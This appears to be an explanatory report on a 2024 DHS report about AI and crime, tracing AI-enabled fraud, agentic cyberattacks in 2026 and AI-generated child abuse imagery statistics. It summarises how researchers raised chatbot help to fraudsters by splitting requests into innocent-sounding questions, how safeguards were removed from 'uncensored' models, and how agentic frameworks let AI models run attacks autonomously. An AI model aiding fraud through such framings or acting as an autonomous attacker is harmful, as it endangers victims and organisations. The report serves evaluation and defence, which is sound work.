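# The 2024 US Homeland Security report on AI and criminal activity

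## What is the report, who wrote it, and what is known of its forecasts?

In autumn 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a report on how artificial intelligence (AI) would change crime, including cybercrime, fraud and synthetic child abuse imagery. DHS is responsible for border security, civilian cybersecurity and disaster response. It also has its own criminal investigators in the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations.

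This account is based on sources other than the report itself: announcements by DHS and a participating firm, trade press, a policy paper that cites the report, and threat assessments that DHS published around the same time. These sources are enough to describe the report's origins fairly confidently, but not to establish what it forecast or recommended.

### Terms

An AI-enabled crime is an offence in which a person uses an AI system to plan, carry out, enlarge or conceal the act. Much of the concern is about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. It can produce deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered audio, images or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not. Criminals use both deepfakes and AI-written messages for social engineering, which is deceiving a person into giving up money, information or access. A common example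 is a phishing e-mail that imitates a bank. "AI-generated CSAM" is child sexual abuse material made or altered with AI.

Criminologists define the scope of AI crime differently. In a 2021 scheme recounted in *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), Hayward and Maas separate crimes with AI (the AI is a tool, as in automated social engineering), crimes against AI (the offender exploits a weakness in an AI system) and crimes by AI (the system acts with some autonomy). In *AI crime*, Maras (2026) starts from David Wall's older typology of cybercrime, which covers crimes against the machine, such as hacking; crimes using the machine, such as fraud; and crimes in the machine, where the content itself is illegal, as with AI-generated CSAM. Maras, who directs a cybercrime centre at John Jay College in New York, adds crimes by the machine as a fourth category and describes it as anticipated.

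The definition of AI-enabled crime given above requires a human offender, so it excludes crimes by AI. It also excludes some attacks on AI. In Maras's scheme, someone who corrupts the data a company uses to train a chatbot commits a crime against the machine, but the crime is AI-enabled only if the attacker used AI to corrupt the data.

### Who wrote it

Sources attribute the report either to the DHS Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans or to a team in the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program (AEP). In the AEP, government and private-sector analysts write unclassified reports together. DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) runs the programme on behalf of the Director of National Intelligence.

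The evidence that the report came from the AEP is circumstantial but fairly strong. In February 2024 Abacode, a cybersecurity firm in Tampa, announced that its chief technology officer, Jeremy Rasmussen, would join that year's AEP team on "the Impact of Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) on Criminal and Illicit Activities". Later that year MeriTalk (2024), a news site on government technology, listed the effects of AI on criminal activities among the subjects of the programme's new teams. *Limiting Nefarious Exploitation* (Trauthig, 2025), a policy paper from Florida International University, links to the report on the DHS website. The linked file is in a folder for October 2024, and its name contains the abbreviations for I&A and the AEP, a shortened form of the team's topic, and digits that look like the date 27 September 2024.

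The topic, sponsor and timing all match, but none of these sources names the team as the report's author or mentions the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans. The AEP is the more likely origin, though this is unconfirmed. The policy office may have commissioned, edited or issued a text that an AEP team drafted, in which case both attributions would be partly right.

### How the programme works, and what it can deliver

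The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, and DHS set up the AEP in 2012. Each year the AEP forms teams of government analysts and people from companies and other outside bodies to work on particular topics. The programme has been fairly stable in size. In 2018 it had nine teams and 110 participants, according to ASIS International (2018), an association of security professionals. In 2024 MeriTalk counted 60 government and 64 private-sector participants on seven new teams and four continuing ones, or about eleven people a team. The government participants came from 17 organisations, including the FBI, the National Security Agency and state and local "fusion centers", where officials from different agencies pool intelligence. The private participants included Amazon, Meta, Citi and Walt Disney. No published list shows which private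 participants, if any, were on the AI crime team.

Abacode gave all seven of the new topics for 2024. Besides AI and crime they were:

- 5G and smart cars
- risk in multinational investment
- the impact of AI on "traditional" human analysis
- a tool kit for programmes that prevent violent extremism
- limited US access to critical raw materials
- competition between the United States and China

One of the continuing teams, on illicit uses of financial technology and cryptocurrency, worked on ground close to that of the AI crime team.

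AEP teams work for six months on a joint product, according to a DHS description that the American Security Project quoted in an account of the 2017 programme. In August 2024 DHS (2024) announced that the year's participants had spent the past six months on their papers and would present them at an online summit, with new teams on 17 September and continuing teams on 18 September. If the AI crime report is an AEP product, its evidence dates mostly from the first eight months of 2024, and its team presented the findings about ten days before the apparent date of the file.

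This seems a good way to find out what criminals are already doing. A bank sees attempted frauds that never reach the police, a social media company sees fake accounts before their owners use them, and an investigator sees the few cases that end in an arrest. Between them, they can spot a new tactic well before it appears in official statistics. The products are unclassified, so a local police department or a small bank can read them too.

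The AEP has clear limits as a way of forecasting. DHS described the purpose of the papers as "recommendations and awareness", which is different from prediction. To be marked right or wrong later, a forecast needs an event, a date and some statement of likelihood. The public descriptions of the AEP include no requirement for teams to provide any of these, and no mention of anyone scoring a team's earlier judgements. The teams also work without classified evidence. In 2024, Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that the government would explore adding classified material to such exchanges in later years, MeriTalk reported.

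Abacode, which sells cybersecurity services, publicised its officer's appointment in a press release. Experts who volunteer from such firms know the subject well, but their business grows when customers fear attacks. This does not make their judgement wrong, and the government members may balance it. It is still a reason to want the evidence behind a forecast as well as the names of the people who made it.

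### What independent accounts reveal about its content

Very little is known of the report's forecasts. In Abacode's announcement, Rasmussen described the subject as having two sides: attackers who use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems or who poison language models, and defenders who use AI to detect and stop attacks. This was one member's view of the topic before the work began, not a finding.

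Trauthig, writing a year after the report came out, links to it in three places. The first is in a passage on transnational crime, which covers both the use of AI against financial crime and criminals' use of generative AI to tailor their approach to each victim. It is unclear which point the link supports. The second accompanies the point that everyone agrees government and business should collaborate, but "the 'how to' is a perennial hurdle", which appears to be a direct quotation. The third seems to support a warning that attackers will probably not limit themselves to an AI system and are more likely to target the hardware, software, networks and people around it.

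The third point is the closest to a forecast, but it gives no date or likelihood. The second shows that the DHS authors considered public-private collaboration, but not what they proposed to do about it. Trauthig's paper also makes six recommendations, including information sharing, streamlined regulation and public awareness campaigns. These are Trauthig's own and aren't evidence of what the DHS report recommended.

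The report's forecasts and recommendations are therefore still unknown. Anyone who wants to test what DHS expected of AI in 2024 has to use other documents.

### What DHS forecast in other documents

The most useful of these is the Homeland Threat Assessment, the yearly public DHS forecast of threats to the United States. Two editions are relevant to the period. Their forecasts are not findings of the AI crime report, even though I&A presented the 2025 edition and also runs the AEP. The assessment is the department's own intelligence judgement, whereas a mixed team works together on an AEP paper.

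In 2023, DHS analysts wrote the *Homeland Threat Assessment* for 2024, which looks one year ahead. They already had some cases to draw on. Hundreds of websites were using a public chatbot to generate content, some of it false or misleading. In June 2023, a social media account of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, shared a deepfake video that disparaged the US president and other Western leaders. DHS reported that malicious actors had "begun testing" AI-developed malware against targets that included pipelines and railways, and that spies were using generative software to improve their social engineering.

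DHS released the 2025 Homeland Threat Assessment on 2 October 2024, according to Security Management's *U.S. Homeland Security Said Threat of Domestic and Foreign Terrorism Remains High*, within days of the apparent date of the AI crime report. The assessment looks ahead to the next fiscal year, which for the US government ran from October 2024 to September 2025. This scope is stated in the opening pages, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *2025 Homeland Threat Assessment by the Department of Homeland Security* (2025). MeriTalk quoted or paraphrased the main passages on AI.

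The table lists the AI forecasts in the two editions. The last column has "none" where DHS gave no date, though the edition's general time horizon presumably applies.

| Edition | Forecast | Wording of likelihood | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Accessible AI tools will bolster adversaries' tactics | "likely" | next year |
| 2024 | AI tools will help hostile states produce cheap, better-quality synthetic text, images and audio | "probably" | next year |
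| 2024 | Russia, China and Iran will use AI to improve influence operations aimed at Americans | "likely" | the 2024 election |
| 2024 | AI-developed malware and AI-assisted coding will make attacks larger, faster and harder to detect | "have the potential to" | none |
| 2024 | AI that the Chinese government is developing will undermine US cyber defences | "could" | none |
| 2024 | AI in scientific research will lead to new chemical compounds that endanger public health | "raises the potential" | none |
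| 2025 | Malicious cyber actors will use generative AI to "incrementally enhance" their malware, scanning and exploit tools, and to improve social engineering | "we expect" | 2025 |
| 2025 | China and Russia will keep using generative AI to widen their influence activities | "expects" (MeriTalk's paraphrase) | fiscal year 2025 |
| 2025 | Foreign terrorist organisations and domestic violent extremists will use generative AI for operations, messaging and recruitment | "will" (MeriTalk's paraphrase) | fiscal year 2025 |
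| 2025 | Tricks that get chatbots past their safety rules will matter for organisations that hold personal data | "may" | none |
| 2025 | Manipulated training data will lead to biased or wrong outputs | "could" | none |
| 2025 | More automation of cyber defence will help to counter attacks | "may help" | none |

Some of these statements are much easier to check than others. Those worded with "could", "may" or "potential" are almost impossible to disprove, because they hold even if nothing happens. The forecasts that states would continue to use AI for propaganda were safe because DHS had already recorded states doing it. None of the forecasts includes a percentage, so a reader cannot tell how much more confidence "we expect" expresses than "probably".

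The forecast of incremental improvement is the most informative of the set because it predicts the size of the change as well as its direction. DHS expected attackers to get better at what they already did, in small steps, over about a year, so either a sudden jump in ability or no change at all would count against the forecast. But DHS applied "incrementally" only to ability, which is just part of what determines harm. In the same edition, as MeriTalk reported, DHS wrote that generative AI was cutting the time and resources needed to write phishing e-mails and scan for vulnerabilities, and that AI was increasing the scope of "an already rising volume of cyber attacks". A criminal who is only slightly more skilled but can approach a hundred times as many victims may do far more damage, so a test of the forecast has to measure skill and volume separately.

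The explicit AI forecasts in the 2024 edition mostly concern hostile states and attacks on infrastructure. They include criminals, if at all, under broad phrases such as "cyber actors". The edition's section on financially motivated cyber attacks does not mention AI. In that section, DHS put losses from e-mail hacking schemes at over $2.7 billion in 2022 and forecast that criminals would "likely" impose significant costs on the economy in the coming year. Among the forecasts that MeriTalk reported from the 2025 edition, the one on malware and social engineering is closest to ordinary fraud. None of the forecasts in the table is about AI-generated CSAM.

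A third DHS document, the science directorate's 99-page *Impacts of Adversarial Use of Generative AI on Homeland Security*, deals with AI alone. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries* describes it as a study of how foreign governments and non-governmental organisations could use forged media as a weapon, and of ways to reduce the risk. The study's eight sets of observations range from AI hardware to milestones on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work), and one set is headed "threats of tomorrow". Its advice on defending against deepfakes covers the need for other methods of stopping their spread and the role of human training and automated analysis of context in detecting them. ExecutiveGov reported no prediction with a date or a likelihood, so the document adds nothing to the table.

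Even precise forecasts of AI-enabled crime are hard to check because the data are poor. Maras says "we don't really know" how widespread it is. Countries share no standard for what counts as AI crime, what to record about it or how to measure it, so most of what the public knows comes from individual prosecutions, government press releases and news reports. It is often unclear whether AI was involved at all. Victims of some telephone frauds have reported hearing a relative's voice crying for help. Maras describes these as cases where people suspected AI-manipulated audio, since a victim's memory of a call cannot show how the caller produced the voice. For child abuse imagery, there is a single national channel for reports, the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs to receive reports of suspected child sexual exploitation online. Its counts have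 the advantage of coming from one source, but they measure reports rather than crimes.

DHS has not publicly updated its forecasts. The Independent reported in March 2026 (*DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office*) that no new Homeland Threat Assessment had appeared since January 2025. A 2026 edition existed in draft. The journalist Ken Klippenstein obtained a copy marked "For Official Use Only" and wrote in *Leaked Doc* that its main subject was domestic terrorism.

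## How have AI-enabled fraud and cybercrime developed since 2024?

Evidence on AI-enabled fraud and cybercrime since 2024 comes from complaint figures, security agencies, tests of AI models and criminal forums. Old fraud schemes seem to have become cheaper to run, though nobody has reliably measured how much AI contributes. AI seems to have changed cybercrime fairly little until autumn 2026, when several agencies reported a wave of automated attacks.

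### How AI changes a scam

Fraudsters ran romance scams and impersonated company bosses long before generative AI. These crimes still follow the same outline, but AI makes the individual steps cheaper. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, a 2026 paper by Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides a fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information about targets, faking an identity, engaging the victim, avoiding detection and scaling up.

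To find targets, fraudsters used to read through profiles and company websites by hand. They can now ask a language model to collect and summarise what a person or firm has made public, so even their first message to a target contains some true details.

Scam scripts have also become better written and translated, according to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). Clumsy grammar is therefore a less useful warning sign, and a gang can approach people whose language none of its members speaks. Spam is also harder to filter, because filters look for recurring text and a model can word every message differently. In an experiment that Mai and colleagues summarise, Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen found that phishing e-mails written by AI models deceived 11% of their older volunteers. The summary gives no comparable figure for e-mails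 written by people, so it is hard to tell how much of that success came from AI.

A fraudster can imitate a voice or a face to reassure a victim who has doubts. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum member who sold intimate content under an invented persona in early 2025. The seller answered messages with a cloned voice, sent a "verification" photo to customers who wanted proof, and reserved live deepfake video calls for very specific cases. Maras describes fraudsters who used deepfakes to pose as homeowners and sell property they didn't own.

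AI could save fraudsters the most by handling many victims at once. A romance scam can take weeks of conversation, which limits how many victims one person can manage but, in theory, not how many a language model can. However, members of the forums complained that a complicated question soon exposes the bot, and Hughes and colleagues found that even automated operations needed a lot of human review. Some fraudsters instead used AI images and voices to give a few victims more convincing attention. Others reported that business was getting worse because the public had become warier and some potential victims now went to chatbots for romance.

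### A worked case: the Arup fraud

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in Hong Kong in January 2024. The police made it public in February, and the British engineering firm Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

The fraud began with a message to an employee in the Hong Kong office about a secret transaction, which appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but the fraudsters then arranged a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Reassured, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from existing footage.

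Most of this was ordinary fraud. E-mail scams also use a supposed senior executive, secrecy and waiting bank accounts. The deepfakes served only to overcome a suspicion that was correct. A call to the real executive on a known number would probably have stopped the fraud, however good the video was. The case came months before the DHS report, so it shows what criminals could already do at the start of 2024 rather than any growth since then.

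### What the complaint figures show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime from the public, received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. In 2025, the latest full year, it received just over a million complaints, and reported losses rose by about a quarter to nearly $21 billion.

In its report for 2025, the FBI counted about 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $893 million. These made up roughly 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The FBI gave no comparable figure for 2024, so these numbers can't show a trend.

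These figures are also hard to interpret. A victim who receives a well-written e-mail usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, which would make the count too low. Some victims may blame AI for a good human impersonator, or mention it because the fraudster was selling a fake "AI trading" scheme, which would make the count too high. The undercount is probably the larger error, since text is the easiest part of a scam to automate and the hardest for a victim to recognise as AI. Even so, this evidence is not enough to attribute the $4 billion rise in total losses to AI.

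Mai and colleagues cite British losses of £106 million a year from romance fraud and an average loss of over £10,000 when fraudsters impersonate a chief executive, but these figures also don't separate out the AI-enabled cases. The *International AI Safety Report* found that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe it is "remains limited" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led this review of the science, with guidance from over 100 experts.

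### How much help a chatbot gives a fraudster

Mai and colleagues asked AI models for help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, then graded the answers. They wrote an opening question and a follow-up for each of the six stages of a fraud, and police and policy experts checked that the scenarios were realistic. The requests had versions for a lone amateur, a lone technical expert and an organised group, each with one openly criminal framing and one that gave an innocent reason, such as research for a security talk. The team put these conversations to fourteen models, for a total of 20,088 evaluations.

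An automated grader scored every answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured whether the answer contained material that a criminal could use. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, a draft that needed more work 3 and ready-to-use material 4. Scores of 5 and 6 were for tools that could carry out tasks themselves. "Information access" measured whether the answer went beyond what experts thought a web search would find.

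Most answers were of little use to a criminal. On actionability, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Actionability scores depended most on the choice of model. Two of the fourteen models were "uncensored", meaning that someone had retrained an openly downloadable model to remove its safeguards, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more on actionability.

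When the researchers split a fraud into innocent-sounding questions, the actionability of the models' answers rose by an average of 0.86 points. The effect was largest for identity theft, where models refused almost every openly criminal request but became more helpful when the same questions looked like security research. Simple standing instructions to ignore the safeguards made no measurable difference. Neither larger nor newer models were consistently more helpful.

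These results support only the conclusion that the text models of that time gave fraudsters limited help when users made little effort to get around the safeguards. Mai and colleagues did not test voice, images or video, which feature in much of the reported AI fraud. They used fixed questions, whereas a real criminal would adapt to each answer, and they did not try more sophisticated ways around the safeguards. They also had experts estimate what a web search would find instead of having people run the searches.

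The models are also old. The earliest came out in about mid-2024 and the newest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. The researchers wrote that very few answers scored 5 or 6 because those scores required autonomous work the models couldn't do. Models could do such work by late 2026, so the study provides a baseline for 2025 but little information about current systems.

### What cybercriminals say to each other

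Hughes and colleagues studied what criminals actually do with AI tools, which laboratory tests cannot show. They searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, using keywords to find 97,895 possibly relevant discussions dated between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and closely analysed a sample of about 3,200.

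They compared the posts with two imagined futures. In the more extreme one, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents give one person the capabilities of a whole criminal gang. In the milder "vibercrime" future, coding assistants bring in more beginners and make skilled people somewhat more productive, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

Up to the end of 2025, activity on the forums looked closer to the milder scenario, and in some respects fell short of it. Members often discussed "dark AI", chatbots sold as free of safeguards, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully to learn or to write working tools. One seller admitted that the product was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results elsewhere. People who could already program saved some time on routine code, but beginners gained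 little, partly because they couldn't spot the model's mistakes and partly because ready-made attack tools were already cheap or free.

AI made more of a difference in businesses that already depended on volume, such as networks of fake social media accounts, junk websites that earn advertising money, and some romance scams. The safeguards on mainstream models also seem to have had some effect. After late 2024, members complained that ways around the safeguards were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. This fits the AI Security Institute's finding that removing safeguards greatly increases the help a criminal gets.

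Hughes and colleagues then extended the data to 10 July 2026. From January on, forum members widely adopted Anthropic's Claude for programming, as legitimate software companies were doing. They used it mostly for general code rather than anything specific to crime, and many who finished a project complained that they couldn't make money from it. Members who used AI agents did so mainly for dull administrative work and running bots.

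The researchers' advice to governments was "don't panic". They argue partly from an absence of evidence. If AI had given criminals a major advantage, the researchers would expect to see people on the forums selling tools and guides based on it. This is reasonable for open forums, where members like to show off and sell things, but weaker for closed gangs and state-backed groups, which the data do not cover, and for tools that criminals can get without buying them on a forum. The data also stop about two months before the British authorities began to see a rise in attacks.

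### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates for months, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. On 3 November, Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws companies were finding.

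Three weeks later, in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, three officials described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This may be consistent with the agency's earlier statements, because victims often discover and report a break-in weeks after it happens. The earlier comparison was also with the enormous number of newly discovered flaws, and attacks could rise a good deal without matching that.

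The officials blamed "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run an attack as a series of steps in which it looks for a weakness, tries it, reads the result and decides what to try next. The framework gives the model its tools, keeps track of what it has learned and determines when a person has to step in. Security professionals built such frameworks to test their own organisations' defences, and attackers now use them on other people's systems. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had identified one called Artex as the most prominent. Attackers had reportedly used it against the European Commission in October.

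*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, as described by Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker picked the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, with almost no further instructions. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of website flaw. CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left such decisions to AI. Many used older, openly available models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

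The NCSC judged that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. The frameworks exploited known weaknesses, and the officials thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. They added that the attacks are "noisy", because a program that tries every way into a system leaves many traces, though future frameworks may be stealthier.

The officials wrote that the tools offered typical attackers no new capability, but also that they amounted to "an uplift in capability". These statements can both be true if the tools save attackers labour rather than give them new techniques. A skilled intruder could always have checked every forgotten password and neglected server at a small company, and although this was rarely worth the time before, it may be now.

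The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI said Artex showed a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

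### Can anyone measure the growth?

Maras objected that no standard data on AI crime exist, and the autumn's evidence only partly resolves this. The NCSC identified AI-assisted attacks but gave no figure for its "marked rise", and the American agencies were just as vague. The FBI does count complaints labelled as involving AI, but the label depends largely on what victims noticed.

The objection is strongest against claims about size, since nobody can responsibly say that AI-enabled crime has doubled or what share of cybercrime it makes up. It is weaker against the claim that automated attacks increased in autumn 2026, because British and American agencies reported them within a few weeks of each other and a private company was seeing attackers hand over decisions to AI. These tools also leave technical traces, which give investigators better evidence of AI use than the victim of a suspicious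 phone call has. Constantin reported that the FBI published 102 internet addresses and a set of "fingerprints" to help defenders recognise Artex. Some of the apparent rise may still come from defenders learning what to look for.

No such independent check exists for fraud. AI very probably makes scams cheaper to run, and total losses are rising, but the evidence does not show how much the lower cost contributes to the rise.

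### Comparison with what DHS expected

The DHS forecast of incremental improvement looks about right for 2025. The models that the AI Security Institute tested gave limited help, and the forums showed skilled people saving time on familiar work.

In autumn 2026, the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in less than three months, which is harder to describe as incremental. The techniques were still old, which fits the DHS forecast. The rise does not count against the forecast because it came after the period DHS was considering, but anyone who had simply extended the 2025 trend would not have expected it.

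The models' capabilities may now be changing quickly too. The British NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, attributes the changed risk to progress in frontier models, the most advanced systems. Older models were still enough for many of the attackers CrowdStrike described.

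## How has AI-generated child abuse imagery developed since 2024?

The amount of AI-generated CSAM has grown since 2024, and video has grown fastest. The best-known statistic, the count of AI-linked reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline, greatly overstated the growth in 2025 because one company filed over a million reports that year, almost all of them mistakenly. The evidence is still better than it is for fraud. NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed, both publish regular figures, but they count different things.

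### Three kinds of imagery and the harm they do

AI-generated CSAM can show a child who does not exist, a real child whose ordinary photograph someone has altered, or a known abuse victim in scenes that never happened. These categories overlap, and neither organisation publishes a separate count for each. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), Childlight, a research institute at the University of Edinburgh, recommends that they separate fully synthetic images, altered depictions of identifiable children, and mixtures of real and synthetic material.

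A wholly synthetic image has no single identifiable victim, but it can still harm real children by wasting investigators' time. When police receive a realistic image, they need to find out whether the child is in danger now. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), its analysts often recognise AI material only because they already know the victims it depicts. They can't recognise an invented child this way, so investigators could spend days looking for someone who doesn't exist. They could also dismiss real abuse as fake. IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that genuine evidence of abuse came from an AI tool. It also argues that synthetic material normalises abuse and makes viewers more likely to abuse children in person, but that claim can't be tested by counting images.

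Altered images of real children have an identifiable victim. Some offenders are classmates who make fake nude images with AI apps and share them around school. Others are strangers who commit sextortion, threatening to publish a sexual image unless the victim sends money or more images. This threat used to depend on a real image, which the child could refuse to send. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which the child refused and the offender made a fake image to use instead.

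Sextortion was growing anyway, and AI's share of it is unknown. According to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of sextortion for money a day in 2025, 37% more than the year before. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who killed themselves after being extorted this way. In many cases the offender still tricks a boy into sending a real image. NCMEC's Fallon McNulty said in Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025) that in late 2023 the organisation noticed the blackmail of children getting much faster.

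NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. An AI-generated image can therefore be a sign that a real child is at risk, so police can't safely dismiss it as fake.

New AI-generated images of known victims prolong the abuse those children have suffered. The AI videos that analysts found in 2025 often included real, recognisable victims, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). Even without AI, images can circulate for decades. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. With AI, offenders can keep making new images of a child long after police have rescued them. These images may also mislead investigators, because they can look like evidence that the abuse is continuing.

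### What the CyberTipline figures count

US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM on their services to the CyberTipline once they know of it. Companies filed over 99% of the 21.3 million reports it received in 2025, and members of the public filed the rest. NCMEC has tracked reports linked to generative AI since January 2023. It counted 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. It has not given a figure for 2026.

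Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) presents an 8,411% rise in "reports of AI-generated CSAM globally". The percentage is correct for a rise from 4,700 to 400,000, but the description is wrong. The reports come from the US system, although many concern users abroad, and a large share do not involve AI-generated CSAM.

Each report is a tip, which may contain many files or none, and several tips may concern the same file or child. Of the images that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025, only 48% were unique, and of the videos only 28%. NCMEC divides the AI-linked reports for 2025 as follows:

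- more than 200,000 had some link to AI but too little detail to show what part it played
- more than 145,000 concerned users who used AI tools to engage with or alter an abuse file
- more than 30,000 concerned users who tried to generate CSAM
- more than 12,000 concerned CSAM that companies found in AI training data
- more than 7,000 concerned users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM
- more than 3,000 concerned other uses, such as exploitation through chat

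About half of the reports therefore do not establish AI's role. Those about training data can concern photographs of real abuse that a developer collected by accident. NCMEC adds together the reports of generating or possessing, trying to generate, and engaging with or altering files, and describes the total as more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. Of these, 145,000 concern abuse files that users put through AI tools, and the description does not show how many led to a new image. Less than 2% of the 400,000 reports clearly concern finished AI-generated material.

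The 4,700 reports for 2023 are also probably an undercount, because NCMEC gave companies no standard way to mark files as AI-generated until October of that year. An undercount would make the later growth look faster than it was.

### Why Amazon filed over a million reports

*The Work Never Stops* (2026), published in March, gave NCMEC's first total for 2025, which was much higher: more than 1.5 million reports, of which Amazon AI Services had filed 1.1 million. Amazon had created this account to report what it found when it automatically scanned material from the public web before using it to train AI models. Such scans compare files with a database of known abuse images. Amazon set the threshold for a match low so that it would miss as little as possible.

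Amazon told Bloomberg that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. The Star published Bloomberg's investigation as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). McNulty told Bloomberg that the reports contained almost nothing about where the files came from or who had shared them, and that NCMEC could do nothing with the reports. Amazon replied that it did not have this information because of how it obtained the data.

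People at Amazon later reviewed the 1,098,047 flagged items and found that 99.6% were false positives. They confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, gave NCMEC the web addresses and retracted the other reports. The figure on NCMEC's website fell from 1.5 million to more than 400,000. NCMEC gave no reason on the page, but the size of the drop matches the retraction. The number of reports in which AI's role was unclear rose at the same time, from 133,000 to more than 200,000. This was probably a correction, since the categories in the earlier breakdown added up to about 70,000 less than the total.

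The public misunderstood the reports for months. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traces the confusion to a July 2025 *New York Times* article with a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. The article gave NCMEC's count of 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

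Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon and the reporting form, which had a single checkbox for generative AI. A company might tick it for a new AI-generated image, a typed request for one, or an old photograph in training data. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed form, but that companies would still decide how much to tell it.

OpenAI was a distant second, filing about 75,000 of the roughly 105,000 reports in the first half of 2025 that did not come from Amazon. If these early figures are comparable with the final ones, companies other than Amazon filed nearly 300,000 AI-linked reports in the second half of the year, almost three times as many as in the first. The increase could be due to more abuse or to more companies checking for it.

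Amazon's scans may have inflated the 2024 figure too. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year. If Amazon labelled them as AI-related, they made up almost half of the 67,000, and growth was slower than it seemed from 2023 to 2024 and faster than it seemed from 2024 to 2025.

Bad reports can also divert investigators from children in danger. The Washington Times (2026) described a Senate report that found some technology companies had flooded investigators with innocuous images, distracting them from valid cases. In 2025 NCMEC alerted police to over 53,000 reports that needed a fast response, including those where a child seemed to be in immediate danger. These made up one in 400 of the reports it received, and useless reports make them harder to find.

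### What the Internet Watch Foundation finds

IWF counts material that its own analysts have examined. They search the open web and the dark web, follow up reports from the public, and assess what they find against UK law. IWF's main AI figures cover only realistic imagery, and it counts drawings and cartoons separately. An IWF "report" is roughly a web page, which may contain many images, whereas a CyberTipline report is a tip that may still be unchecked.

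In 2024, IWF recorded a 380% rise in actionable reports of AI-generated material, those in which analysts confirmed illegal content. The numbers were still small, with 193 such reports in 2024 and 491 in 2025, a further rise of 154%, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The number of images and videos in those reports rose by just 14% in 2025, to 8,029, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

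Despite that modest total, there was a large shift from still images to video. The table's 2024 figure for images is IWF's two-year total minus the 2025 total and the 2024 videos.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | no figure |
| Still images | about 7,000 | about 4,500 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | no figure |

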